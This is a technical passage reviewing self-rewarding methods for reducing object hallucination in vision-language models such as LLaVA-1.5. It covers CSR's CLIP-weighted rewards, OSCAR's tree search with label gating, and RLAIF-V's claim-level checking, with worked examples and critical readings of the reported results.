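When Zhang and colleagues replaced PSRD's trained judge with an ordinary CLIP model, the vision-language model hallucinated more. Zhou and colleagues brought the full self-rewarding loop to images with Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR), which nevertheless uses an ordinary CLIP score as its visual signal. CLIP turns an image and a text into vectors with separate encoders, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is higher when the text matches the image better. CSR combines this score with the model's own probability for a sentence, because that probability can be high even when the sentence depends little on the image.

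### How CSR builds its preference pairs

CSR writes and scores a description one sentence at a time. The self-score of a sentence $s$, written $R_T(s)$, is the product of its token probabilities, with no correction for length. The image score is

$$R_I(s) = \max\big(100\cos(F_I(v), F_T(s)),\ 0\big)$$

where $F_I(v)$ is CLIP's vector for the image and $F_T(s)$ its vector for the sentence. The reward is a weighted sum of the two:

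$$R(s) = \lambda R_I(s) + (1-\lambda) R_T(s)$$

The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.9, which puts most of the weight on the image score. One round goes like this:

1. The model generates several candidates for the first sentence. The search uses five beams in five groups and penalizes similarity between the groups, so that the candidates differ.
2. A program computes each candidate's reward and keeps the $k$ sentences with the highest rewards and the $k$ with the lowest.
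3. The model continues each of these with several candidates for the next sentence. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the descriptions end.
4. The program adds up the sentence rewards in each finished description. The description with the highest total becomes the chosen response and the one with the lowest total becomes the rejected response.
5. DPO updates the model on these pairs, with the model from the previous round as the reference copy. The next round uses the same images and prompts.

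The search also keeps the worst sentences because DPO needs a bad description as well as a good one, and the low-scoring branches supply a bad one that the model itself wrote. Scoring by sentence is partly necessary because CLIP's text encoder accepts only short texts, so the researchers limit each new sentence to 74 tokens. The reference copy changes every round, so the loss only limits how much the model changes within a round, and the model can drift further from its starting point over several rounds.

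### Two sentences scored by the printed formulas

In this example, a street photograph shows a bus but no traffic light, and the two candidate sentences are ten tokens each. The probabilities and cosines below are invented.

| Sentence | Probability per token | $R_T$ | Cosine | $R_I$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A blue and white bus drives down the street." | 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 30 | 27.00 |
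| "A traffic light hangs above the street." | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 27 | 24.33 |

The model assigns the traffic-light sentence about twelve times the probability of the bus sentence, but this adds only 0.03 to that sentence's reward. $R_T$ cannot exceed 1, so with a weight of 0.1 it contributes at most 0.1. If the cosines of two sentences differ by more than about 0.001, CLIP alone determines which ranks higher, so by these formulas CSR would hardly be self-rewarding.

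Adding up the sentence rewards causes another problem, because the longest description would usually score highest. $R_I$ is never negative, so every extra sentence raises the total, even a false one. A description with only the bus sentence gets 27 points, and one that also mentions the traffic light gets about 51.

The rewards that Zhou and colleagues report do not fit these formulas. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the mean reward is between 0.49 and 0.51 for chosen responses and between 0.46 and 0.48 for rejected ones. To get a reward of 0.5 from the printed formula, even a single sentence would need a cosine of about 0.005, practically no match with the image. The implementation must therefore put the scores on a different scale, but the paper gives no formula for this. The researchers' code for the 13B model also differs from the printed algorithm in that its sentence search ranks candidates by log-probability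 and does not use CLIP. The code apparently applies the image score only afterwards.

The scale of $R_I$ can change which response ranks first. Without the factor of 100, the bus sentence would get 0.273 and the traffic-light sentence 0.278, so the hallucination would rank first. Reproducing CSR therefore requires knowing the scaling as well as the value of $\lambda$.

### Results on LLaVA-1.5

Zhou and colleagues trained the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 for three rounds. They used about 13,000 images and prompts from LLaVA's instruction data, with some prompts asking for detailed descriptions and others for complex reasoning. They trained with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns small matrices that are added to them. Fine-tuning took about 3.5 hours for the smaller model and 5 hours for the larger one on a single A100 graphics processor.

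Their main baseline was plain self-rewarding. LLaVA-1.5 wrote two responses to each prompt and was then prompted to choose the better one, answering only "response 1" or "response 2". The researchers then trained it on these choices, using the same images and prompts as for CSR. The table gives CHAIR on 500 COCO images, POPE accuracy and the score on LLaVA-W, a set of 60 open-ended questions about 24 images.

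| Model | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | POPE | LLaVA-W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.8 | 14.9 | 85.90 | 63.4 |
| Plain self-rewarding | 24.0 | 6.7 | 86.88 | 61.2 |
| CSR | 21.0 | 6.0 | 87.01 | 71.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 48.3 | 14.1 | 85.90 | 70.7 |
| Plain self-rewarding | 37.0 | 8.8 | 86.58 | 65.6 |
| CSR | 28.0 | 7.3 | 87.30 | 74.7 |

On the 7B model, CSR lowered CHAIR_S by 27.8 points, while plain self-rewarding lowered it by 24.8. The 3-point difference amounts to 15 captions out of 500. Its standard error is about 2.6 points if the two sets of captions are treated as independent samples, so it could be due to chance. On the 13B model, CSR's advantage over plain self-rewarding is 9 points, or about three standard errors, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

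The LLaVA-W scores support CSR more strongly. Plain self-rewarding reduced hallucination but worsened both models' answers to open-ended questions, while CSR improved them by 7.7 points on the 7B model and 4.0 on the 13B model. LLaVA-W has only 60 questions, so these figures are also uncertain, but the pattern is the same at both sizes.

None of this isolates the effect of CLIP, because CSR also replaces two independent samples with a sentence search, and a prompted verdict with a probability. The researchers' tests of the weight $\lambda$ are more informative. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B for three rounds at each of three values of $\lambda$, and separately tried each score alone. For the single scores, they report only an average over twelve benchmark figures, in which they subtract CHAIR_S and CHAIR_I from 100 so that higher is better. The averages in the three middle rows below were calculated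 the same way from their published scores.

| Weight on the CLIP score | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | LLaVA-W | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-score only) | – | – | – | 68.5 |
| 0.1 | 40.8 | 10.2 | 66.7 | 69.3 |
| 0.5 | 28.2 | 6.7 | 68.2 | 70.8 |
| 0.9 | 21.0 | 6.0 | 71.1 | 72.1 |
| 1 (CLIP score only) | – | – | – | 67.5 |

With a weight of 0.1, CHAIR_S is 40.8, far above the 24.0 that the same model reached with prompted verdicts. This would be expected if the language prior that leads the model to invent objects also raises the probability of the sentences containing them. Asking the model for a verdict works better than using its probabilities as the score, and CLIP seems to be correcting a self-score that was already weak. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether CLIP would also improve a prompted verdict.

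The last row is harder to explain. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.9 gains 3.6 points, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 loses 4.6. Under the printed formulas, weights of 0.9 and 1 would choose nearly the same pairs and produce nearly the same model, so the self-score must have had more influence in practice. Perhaps it keeps the text fluent, since CLIP alone could reward clumsy sentences that match the picture. But the runs may also have differed in other ways. The researchers report an average of 72.39 for CSR in the single-score comparison, which matches their 7B model after five rounds, but they do not say how many rounds the single-score versions had.

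On the 13B model, the average was 68.1 before training, 68.1 with the self-score alone, 69.2 with CLIP alone and 72.0 with both. Neither score alone beat plain self-rewarding, whose averages, calculated the same way, are 70.3 for the 7B model and 69.4 for the 13B model. The hallucination metrics CHAIR_S and CHAIR_I also weigh heavily in these averages, accounting for more than half of the total gain after three rounds on the 7B model.

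### Further rounds and longer captions

The researchers continued the training to five rounds. The table gives CHAIR_S and the average caption length.

| Rounds | 7B CHAIR_S | 7B length | 13B CHAIR_S | 13B length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.8 | 89.0 | 48.3 | 89.7 |
| 1 | 26.6 | 80.6 | 36.0 | 98.9 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 82.6 | 36.0 | 105.0 |
| 3 | 21.0 | 83.3 | 28.0 | 107.8 |
| 4 | 19.0 | 81.3 | 27.4 | 112.3 |
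| 5 | 18.3 | 82.1 | 28.0 | 102.4 |

Most of the 7B model's improvement came in the first round, which was enough to bring CHAIR_S below the 29.7 reported for the same model trained on RLHF-V's human corrections. POPE accuracy rose from 85.90 to 86.94 in that round and barely changed afterwards. The 13B model improved unevenly, although the method is meant to improve step by step. Its second round did not improve CHAIR_S, and its third lowered it by 8 points.

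The 13B model did not reduce its hallucinations simply by writing less, since its captions were 20% longer after three rounds. The 7B captions became about 6% shorter, which is too little to account for a fall of more than half in CHAIR_S. But a long caption can still leave out objects, and Zhou and colleagues do not report coverage.

The CLIP scores of both the chosen and rejected responses in the preference pairs rose over the rounds, which the researchers interpret as closer agreement with the image. However, the training selects for this score, so the rise is weak evidence of better perception. The researchers add that the two responses became more alike, which made the pairs harder to tell apart and the learning stronger. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the gap between their mean rewards shrank from 0.033 to 0.025 between the first and second rounds, then stayed between 0.026 and 0.027.

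CSR had a smaller effect on Vila-7B, a newer model that hallucinated less before training. Three rounds lowered its CHAIR_S from 31.0 to 28.0 and its CHAIR_I from 8.8 to 8.2, while POPE rose from 85.50 to 87.31. Much of the large drop on LLaVA-1.5 may therefore come from correcting errors that a better base model does not make.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Zhou and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for adding an image score. They replace images, prompts and responses with vectors of numbers and assume that the correct response is

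$$y^* = V_1^* v + V_2^* q + \varepsilon$$

where $v$ is the image, $q$ the prompt and $\varepsilon$ random noise. The matrices $V_1^*$ and $V_2^*$ determine how much the correct response depends on each. The model has matrices of its own, $V_1$ and $V_2$, and its responses scatter around $V_1 v + V_2 q$. Its self-score for a response is the negative squared distance from that centre, so it gives the highest score to its most typical response.

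Write $w$ for the weight on the image score. The response with the highest combined reward is then

$$y_w = V_1 v + V_2 q + \frac{w}{2(1-w)}\,a(v)$$

where $a(v)$ is the direction in which the image score rises fastest. (The proof in the paper leaves out the 2, which does not affect the argument.) The image score therefore pushes the chosen response towards the image, and pushes harder as $w$ grows. Since DPO trains the model towards the chosen response, the next model depends more on the image than the last one did.

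To measure quality, the researchers suppose that someone wants to predict an outcome $z$, which is a linear function of the correct response, from the response the model gives. The loss is the error of the best linear prediction:

$$L(y) = \min_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(z - \beta^\top y)^2\big]$$

The theorem states that for some $w$ above 0, the expected loss after the next round is lower than with $w = 0$. It assumes that the correct response depends much more on the image than on the prompt, while the model's response depends much more on the prompt.

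An example with single numbers shows why the result holds. Let the image and the prompt be independent numbers with a variance of 1. Suppose the correct response equals the image, but the model repeats the prompt. With $w = 0$, the response contains no information about the image and the loss is 1. If $a(v)$ is the image itself, the loss is 0.8 at $w = 0.5$ and 0.05 at $w = 0.9$. The paper's proof works in much the same way, since it takes $V_1 = 0$, which describes a model that ignores the image completely and would improve with almost any information about it.

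The paper uses $\lambda$ inconsistently. In the method section, $\lambda$ is the weight on the CLIP score, so $\lambda = 1$ means CLIP alone. The theory section repeats that formula but then describes $\lambda = 1$ as the case without an image score, and the proof applies $\lambda$ to the self-score. Under the first definition, the theorem would mean that adding some self-score improves on CLIP alone. The theorem does not prove this, although the experiments on LLaVA-1.5 suggest that it is also true.

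The theorem does not single out a weight of 0.9, since it only guarantees that some positive weight helps. It covers one round and assumes unlimited data and CLIP vectors that recover the underlying content of image and text. Under the assumption about CLIP, the loss in the example with single numbers keeps falling as $w$ approaches 1, but in the experiments on the 7B model CLIP alone did worse than all three mixtures. The theory does not account for that result. It also does not cover mistakes that CLIP and the model share, which are a real possibility because Zhou and colleagues chose a CLIP model whose image encoder matches LLaVA-1.5's.

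The loss is also an unusual measure of accuracy because it depends on how much information about the outcome one can extract from the response. Since $\beta$ can reverse or rescale the response without increasing the loss, a response that was always the exact opposite of the correct one would have the same loss as the correct one. The theorem is therefore about whether a model uses the image, which it can do while still describing the image wrongly.

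### What a CLIP score misses

CLIP learns from images paired with captions. For image $v_i$ with caption $t_i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(F_I(v_i), F_T(t_i))/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(F_I(v_i), F_T(t_j))/\tau)}$$

where $j$ runs over all captions in the same training batch and $\tau$ is a constant that sets the scale. The loss is small when the image matches its own caption much better than the others. CLIP also learns the reverse task of matching each caption to its image.

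What CLIP learns from matching images to captions depends on the other captions in the batch. Suppose one image shows two dogs to the left of a bench, and the other captions are about pizzas, aeroplanes and kitchens. Recognizing dogs and a bench is enough to find the right caption. Training would rarely require CLIP to distinguish two dogs from three, or the left of the bench from the right. It also provides little practice with negation, because people seldom write captions about what a photograph does not contain. A CLIP score could therefore be almost as high for "There is no traffic light" as for "There is a traffic light", since both mention a traffic light.

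Small objects are difficult for a related reason. *CorrCLIP* (2025), which adapts CLIP to outlining objects in an image, reports that this same training objective makes CLIP prioritize the meaning of the whole image and distinguish poorly between patches, the small squares into which the encoder divides the image. A cup on a distant shelf fills only one or two patches and probably has little effect on the image's vector. Similarly, a sentence with five real objects and one invented object also gets a single vector, in which the real objects can hide the invented one.

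Two examples from the CSR paper fit this account. The untrained 13B model described one photograph as a street scene with two little girls and their mother, along with benches, umbrellas, a clock and a handbag. By the second round, all four kinds of object were gone, and the setting had become a zoo with a large animal. The people kept changing, from a man holding a baby in the first round to a woman next to two children in the second and a woman holding her child in the third. In the other example, the third-round model calls a red bus "a red truck". These are only two cases, and the researchers picked them to show progress, but the objects in the zoo description improved more clearly than the number of people and their actions.

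*Controlling Multimodal LLMs* (2025) gives more systematic evidence. Its method, MRGD, uses rewards to steer a model as it writes and lets the user trade completeness for fewer hallucinations. One version takes its hallucination reward from SigLIP, a relative of CLIP trained to judge whether each image and text match, independently of the rest of the batch. Another uses a reward model based on Google's vision-language model PaliGemma and trained on about 32,000 preference pairs. SigLIP reduced hallucinations, but at the strongest setting the trained reward model did better by 9.8% on CHAIR_S, 2.7% on CHAIR_I and 2.3% on recall, which measures coverage. Since the trained model also had higher recall, caution alone cannot explain its advantage on hallucinations. However, its training data included RLHF-V and POVID, so its advantage depends on the human corrections and GPT-4V output that self-rewarding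 is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Looking ahead and looking closer

Some researchers use CLIP without the self-score. *CLIP-DPO* (2024) uses CLIP to rank captions the model wrote, then trains the model on the resulting pairs. It reports clearly fewer hallucinations than before training on LLaVA-1.5-7B and on three versions of MobileVLM-v2, a family of smaller models. This seems to conflict with the poor result for CLIP alone in the CSR experiments, but the two methods generate and select captions differently, so that result may be specific to CSR's sentence search. Deng, Chen and Hooi, in a 2024 paper also called *Seeing is Believing*, use CLIP to guide the model while it writes, without training it.

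A different weakness of CSR is that its reward for a sentence ignores what comes next. A sentence can match the image well and still lead the model into a hallucination, as when a good description of a kitchen counter invites a microwave. *Scaling Inference Time Search* (2025) addresses this with VisVM, a separate model that predicts how well the rest of the description will match the image. Its training data consist of 378,000 examples, each with an image, a sentence, that sentence's CLIP score and the sentence that followed. VisVM learns by temporal-difference learning, in which the value of a sentence is its own score plus a discounted value for the next one:

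$$V(s_t) \approx r(s_t) + 0.9\,V(s_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the CLIP score. Suppose one sentence scores 0.30 but leads to a final sentence that scores 0.20, while another scores 0.28 and leads to one that scores 0.30. Their values are 0.48 and 0.55, so VisVM would rank the second higher, although a search using only the current CLIP score would choose the first.

In evaluations by GPT and by people, captions from the VisVM search did better than captions from a search guided by the CLIP score alone. Evaluators preferred them to the model's ordinary output 74% of the time. Fine-tuning two models on their own VisVM captions raised average performance across nine benchmarks by 10.8% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 7.3% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Training VisVM took 400 GPU hours (50 hours on eight A100s), compared with 3.5 for fine-tuning the 7B model in CSR. VisVM also shares CLIP's weaknesses because it predicts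 future CLIP scores, so it will not help correct a miscount of dogs if CLIP cannot tell two from three.

CLIP similarity was still used as a reward in 2026. The model card for *Re3Cap-CLIP-LLaVA1.5-7B* describes a version of LLaVA-1.5 trained by reinforcement learning to raise the CLIP score of its captions. The developers added two components that check each caption for hallucinations and omissions and suggest improvements. Checking for omissions makes sense because a caption can match an image well overall while leaving out much of what the image shows.

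The alternative is to make the comparison itself finer. *UNMATCH* (2026), which deals with checking claims about images, describes an earlier model called FILIP that compares individual words with individual patches. Each word gets the similarity of the patch that matches it best. In the direction from text to image, averaging over the $T$ words of a sentence gives

$$S(v,s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \max_j \cos(t_i, p_j)$$

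where $t_i$ is now the vector for word $i$ and $p_j$ the vector for patch $j$. FILIP also matches in the other direction, from patches to words. In a street scene without a traffic light, "bus" and "street" should each find a patch that fits, while "light" should not. The low value shows which word is suspect, information that is lost when a whole sentence has one vector. Counts and positions remain a problem, since "dogs" finds a good patch whether there are two dogs or three, and on either side of the bench.

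This kind of matching also depends on how the model was trained. FILIP was trained to match words with patches, but SigLIP was trained only to match whole images with whole texts. *UNMATCH* uses SigLIP's vectors for words and patches, but treats them as rough signs of affinity and warns against reading them as probabilities that a word refers to part of the image. Word-level scores from an ordinary CLIP model would need the same caution.

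*Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) gets a finer signal without CLIP. It trains a separate reward model and scores each token based on its log-probability under that model, given the image, the question and the preceding text. The scores add up to a reward for the whole response, and training on preference pairs makes this total higher for preferred responses. Earlier methods that guided each token with a response-level reward had to complete a whole response for every candidate token before scoring it. This method needs only one pass through each of the two models for the next token. The reward can single out an invented word, but how well it does so depends on the preference pairs used in training.

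*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence Level Early Intervention* (2025) uses more specific preference pairs, each contrasting a sentence that contains a hallucinated object with one that fits the same context without that object. The hallucinated object therefore determines which sentence is rejected during training, whether or not it lowers the whole sentence's similarity score.

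## Checking a description sentence by sentence and claim by claim

Scoring single words against the image gives a more precise signal than scoring whole sentences. Asking the vision-language model itself narrower questions can also give a more precise signal. In OSCAR (Online Self-CAlibRation), Chen and colleagues have the model check each sentence of its description for objects that are not in the image. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) split a response into single claims and ask about each one.

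### Why a narrow question is easier

When a model writes a free description, it chooses each word from its whole vocabulary. A question such as "Is there a microwave in this image?" names the thing to look for and has only two reasonable answers. Chen and colleagues argue that the language prior therefore has less influence on the answers to such questions.

Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, measured how much a false description of an image reduces a model's accuracy on the next question. They constructed conversations in which the model appeared to have already described the image. ChatGPT had written these descriptions to contradict the image and support a particular wrong answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 71.24% of the 4,973 questions correctly when it saw only the image and the question,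 but 14.96% when the false description came first. GPT-4V's accuracy fell much less, from 60.49% to 52.00%.

These descriptions were designed to mislead, but in a smaller test Zhong and colleagues used hallucinations from the models' own captions. They asked questions that the models could answer correctly without the caption. When the caption was included, the models repeated the hallucination in more than 59% of their answers. Wang and Lai found a much weaker effect when they put the caption back before the self-check, perhaps because they only asked yes/no questions about single objects. The size of the effect is uncertain, but both results favour using a judge that does not see the rest of the description.

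Chen and colleagues tested whether LLaVA-1.5-7B could detect its own hallucinations. The model captioned 500 COCO images, and they asked it whether each hallucinated object was in the image. When it answered no, they deleted the object from the caption. CHAIR_S fell from 49.0 to 36.0 and CHAIR_I from 14.3 to 9.3. If CHAIR_I pools all mentions, the model must have answered no for about 39% of the hallucinated ones. Out of every 1,000 mentions, 143 were hallucinated at first, and removing 55 of them leaves 88 out of 945, or 9.3%. The 39% rate is well below the one Wang and Lai found for the same model, so the result probably depends on how researchers ask the question and count the results.

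Chen and colleagues also asked only about objects they already knew to be hallucinated, so the test does not measure how often the judge would wrongly deny real objects. A judge that answered "No" to every question would bring CHAIR_S down to 0.

In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, Han, Hao and colleagues (2025) checked "Yes" and "No" answers by hand, using 100 questions based on LLaVA-1.5-7B's own responses. For whether an object exists, "No" was right 94% of the time and "Yes" 97%. The figures were 80% and 82% for attributes, and 77% and 74% for relations between objects. These six percentages are rough, because each is based on only about 17 answers on average. Still, they suggest that narrow questions work considerably better for checking whether objects exist than for checking their attributes or relations.

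### How OSCAR searches for a description

A sentence can pass a check and still lead to a hallucination later. VisVM, the value model from the previous section, was trained to predict this. OSCAR instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs, to write possible continuations and check them. Each node in the search tree is an unfinished description, and each move adds one sentence. The search repeats four steps.

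1. **Selection.** Starting from an empty description, the program moves through the tree by choosing the sentence $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,p(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $s$ is the description so far, $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of adding sentence $a$, and $p(a \mid s)$ is the sentence's length-corrected probability. $N(s)$ counts visits to the description, and $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried the sentence there. The second term shrinks with every try, which makes the search more likely to try other sentences. Chen and colleagues set $c$ to 1.

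2. **Expansion.** At the end of the path, the model samples several possible next sentences, and the program discards those that are too similar.

3. **Evaluation.** Each new sentence gets a reward for itself and another for the complete description it leads to.

4. **Backpropagation.** The program passes the results back up the tree and updates the values of the earlier sentences.

For the first reward, the model sees the image and the new sentence, and must say whether the sentence mentions objects that are not present. The reward is the probability that it answers "No":

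$$r_{\text{proc}}(a) = p(\text{No} \mid v, a)$$

The question is worded so that a "yes" lowers a sentence's score. This is useful because a model that tends to say yes will affirm its hallucinations in an ordinary self-check. With this wording, the same tendency lowers the score of every sentence, and if it lowers them all equally, their order stays the same.

For the second reward, the model completes the description from this point by always taking the most probable next token. A program picks out the objects in the completed text, maps them to COCO categories and compares them with the labels that the dataset provides for the image. This comparison is the gate. If the text mentions a category that is not among the labels, the reward is zero. Otherwise, a prompt asks for a single score from 0 to 10 for logical consistency, fluency and lack of redundancy:

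$$r_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \text{score}/10 & \text{if every object is among the labels} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The value of the node is $r_{\text{proc}} + r_{\text{out}}$, which lies between 0 and 2. To pass it back up the tree, the program computes

$$Q(s_t,a) = \text{value}(s_{t+1}) - \text{value}(s_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the description after adding sentence $a$. $V(s_{t+1})$ is the average $Q$ of the sentences tried after it, weighted by visits, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later results.

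### A small tree with numbers

Suppose a street photograph has labels only for a bus and a person. The search tries two opening sentences and two continuations of each. It visits each continuation once, and the description ends there. All numbers here are invented, $\gamma$ is 1, and the empty description has a value of 0.

| Sentence | $r_{\text{proc}}$ | $r_{\text{out}}$ | Value | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
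| A. "A bus waits at an intersection." | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| A1. "A traffic light hangs above it." | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.55 |
| A2. "Several cars wait behind it." | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | −0.25 |
| B. "A blue and white bus drives down the street." | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.70 | 1.15 |
| B1. "A person stands on the pavement." | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.70 | 0.00 |
| B2. "A bench stands on the pavement." | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | −1.10 |

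Sentence A is true and scores slightly higher than B on the sentence check. But the model's most probable continuation of A adds a traffic light, so A gets no value from the gate. Both continuations of A also lower its value. Their average $Q$ is −0.40, so $Q$ for A is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. The continuations of B average −0.55, so $Q$ for B is 1.70 − 0.55 = 1.15. The search therefore ranks B above A, although the sentence check alone would rank A first.

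OSCAR takes preference pairs from this tree in two ways. First, it adds up the $Q$ values along each path, which gives 0.00 for A–A1, 0.30 for A–A2, 1.15 for B–B1 and 0.05 for B–B2. B–B1 has the highest total and becomes the chosen response, while A–A1 has the lowest and becomes the rejected one. Second, it follows the best path and pairs each sentence with its worst sibling if their $Q$ values differ by at least 0.05. This adds two pairs, B over A and, with B as the opening sentence, B1 over B2.

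The pair "B over A" trains the model to avoid a true sentence because of what the model would probably write after it. The search prevents later hallucinations this way, but it may also make the model less willing to mention the intersection.

The printed selection formula seems to explore very little. For a ten-token sentence with a probability of 0.11, dividing by the length to the power of 1.25 to correct for length reduces this to 0.006. After 16 visits to the description, an untried sentence would get a bonus of only 0.024, much less than typical differences in $Q$ in the example. The implementation may scale the probabilities differently.

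### The labels in the gate

Chen and colleagues present OSCAR as a way for a model to learn from its own ability to verify. The sentence check works this way, but the gate relies on the dataset's labelled objects, so the method is not purely self-judged and could not run in this form on unlabelled photographs.

The labels also use the same COCO categories as CHAIR. A caption passes the gate if it mentions no category missing from the image's labels. CHAIR_S uses almost the same rule but also accepts objects mentioned in human captions. Training therefore rewards the model for nearly the same thing the test measures. Neither the gate nor CHAIR would detect a hallucinated street lamp, because COCO has no category for it. AMBER is a better check on OSCAR because it has its own images and object lists.

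Neither reward measures completeness. A description can pass the gate by mentioning very little, and the quality score covers consistency, fluency and redundancy. This omission probably contributed to the fall in coverage on AMBER.

### Results over three rounds

Chen and colleagues trained both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 for three rounds, with 120,000 preference pairs per round. The updated model ran the search again before each new round. Their self-rewarding baseline used the same hallucination check but built its pairs with beam search, which keeps only the best few candidates at each step. The last column shows scores on MM-Vet, a test of general abilities with images.

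| Model | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | AMBER Hal | POPE F1 | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.0 | 14.3 | 31.2 | 85.87 | 32.5 |
| Self-rewarding | 38.4 | 11.2 | 27.5 | 85.93 | 32.8 |
| OSCAR, round 1 | 32.0 | 9.7 | 22.1 | 86.04 | 32.9 |
| OSCAR, round 2 | 28.6 | 9.0 | 19.4 | 86.07 | 33.8 |
| OSCAR, round 3 | 27.6 | 8.2 | 17.2 | 86.22 | 34.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44.8 | 11.8 | 30.3 | 86.67 | 37.6 |
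| Self-rewarding | 35.2 | 9.6 | 24.6 | 86.78 | 36.8 |
| OSCAR, round 1 | 16.4 | 5.8 | 13.3 | 86.89 | 37.4 |
| OSCAR, round 2 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 9.9 | 87.20 | 35.6 |
| OSCAR, round 3 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 8.0 | 87.26 | 36.5 |

CHAIR_S fell by 88% for the 13B model and 44% for the 7B model. Hallucination on AMBER also fell by much more for the 13B model, so training on COCO labels cannot have only fitted the models to the CHAIR program. POPE scores barely changed for either model, which suggests that the training mostly changed how the models describe images and did little for their answers to direct questions about objects. However, F1 on AMBER's yes/no questions rose from 75.5 to 80.2 for the 7B model and from 69.1 to 74.6 for the 13B model, which partly conflicts with this interpretation.

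OSCAR raised the 7B model's MM-Vet score by 2.1 points but lowered the 13B model's by 1.1, so on this test the claim that OSCAR also improves general abilities holds only for the 7B model.

The comparison with CSR, which needs no object labels, is also mixed. CSR did better on the 7B model, with a CHAIR_S of 21.0 after three rounds against OSCAR's 27.6, where lower is better. It did much worse on the 13B model, with 28.0 against OSCAR's 5.4. The two teams evaluated their models separately, so small differences mean little, but the gap of more than 20 points on the 13B model is probably real.

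### How much the self-check contributes

To separate the parts of the method, Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B for one round with different combinations.

| Training signal | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.3 |
| Sentence check, no tree search | 46.7 | 13.8 |
| Sentence check with tree search | 45.6 | 13.5 |
| Gate and quality score with tree search | 44.0 | 12.6 |
| Both rewards with tree search | 32.0 | 9.7 |

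Using only the model's own sentence check lowered CHAIR_S by 3.4 points, and using only the gated reward lowered it by 5.0. Using both lowered it by 17.0, about twice the sum of the separate gains. Chen and colleagues conclude that the parts reinforce each other. One plausible reason is that the gate gives zero to every description with a labelled category error, however many errors it has, so it cannot rank those descriptions, while the sentence check can. The sentence check, in turn, does not take into account what follows the sentence.

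Chen and colleagues compare 46.7 with 32.0 in the table and attribute the difference to the tree search, but the second version also adds the gate, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the search. The two versions with the sentence check alone do isolate it, and there the search gained 1.1 points, which could easily be chance. These runs do not show how well both rewards would do without the search.

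The self-rewarding baseline scores sentences with the same check and does not use tree search, much like the second row of this table, yet its CHAIR_S is 38.4 and the second row's is 46.7. The baseline may have had more rounds of training, but Chen and colleagues do not say how many it had.

The third row is the most relevant to whether a model can learn from its own verdicts. Deleting the objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B classified as absent lowered CHAIR_S to 36.0, while one round of training on its sentence-level verdicts lowered it only to 45.6. Either the model is much less accurate when asked about a whole sentence than about a single object, or training fails to carry most of its judgement into the updated weights. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

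### Training on a stronger model's captions

Chen and colleagues argue for self-generated data based on the finding that LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated more after fine-tuning on captions from the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B. They used AMBER to compare three sources of text, with 10,000 examples from each.

| Source of the training captions | CHAIR | Hal | Cog |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.6 | 31.2 | 3.6 |
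| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.2 | 62.7 | 6.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B itself, unselected | 7.5 | 30.6 | 3.4 |
| Chosen responses from OSCAR | 4.5 | 15.4 | 1.4 |

The teacher's captions doubled the share of descriptions with a hallucination, but the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated rose only from 7.6% to 9.2%. Much of the first increase may come from longer descriptions. If every mention had the same independent chance of being wrong, the first row would imply about five objects per description and the second about ten. The comparison includes neither caption length nor coverage, so it does not show whether the student also described more of what was in the image.

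Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024) independently support the basic concern in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, where they report that small vision-language models struggle to learn from long, detailed captions without also hallucinating more. Their solution, KnowAda, adapts the captions to what the student model already knows and can see. In tests on several models with up to 7 billion parameters, it reduced hallucinations while keeping the descriptions detailed. Captions from a stronger source can therefore still be useful if someone first removes the details the student cannot make out.

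The last row of the table shows that imitating 10,000 of OSCAR's chosen responses worked about as well as three rounds of DPO, which ended with a CHAIR of 4.5 and a Hal of 17.2. Imitating unselected captions changed almost nothing, so the gain must come from the selection. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, at least, choosing good text seems to matter more than the preference loss. But the selection also used the labels in the gate, so this result is not evidence that the model can select equally well by itself.

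### Splitting a response into claims

Yu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on RLHF-V, designed RLAIF-V to get reliable feedback from open models. The model first samples several responses to the same image and prompt. The sampling settings stay the same and only the random seed changes, so that the responses differ more in content than in style. The scoring then has three steps:

1. A language model splits each response into claims, written as self-contained sentences, and leaves out opinions.
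2. It turns every claim into a yes/no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" The judge, a vision-language model, sees the image and the question and gives a probability for each answer.
3. A program counts the claims for which "No" is more probable than "Yes". If this number is $n_{\text{rej}}$, the score of the response is

$$S = -n_{\text{rej}}$$

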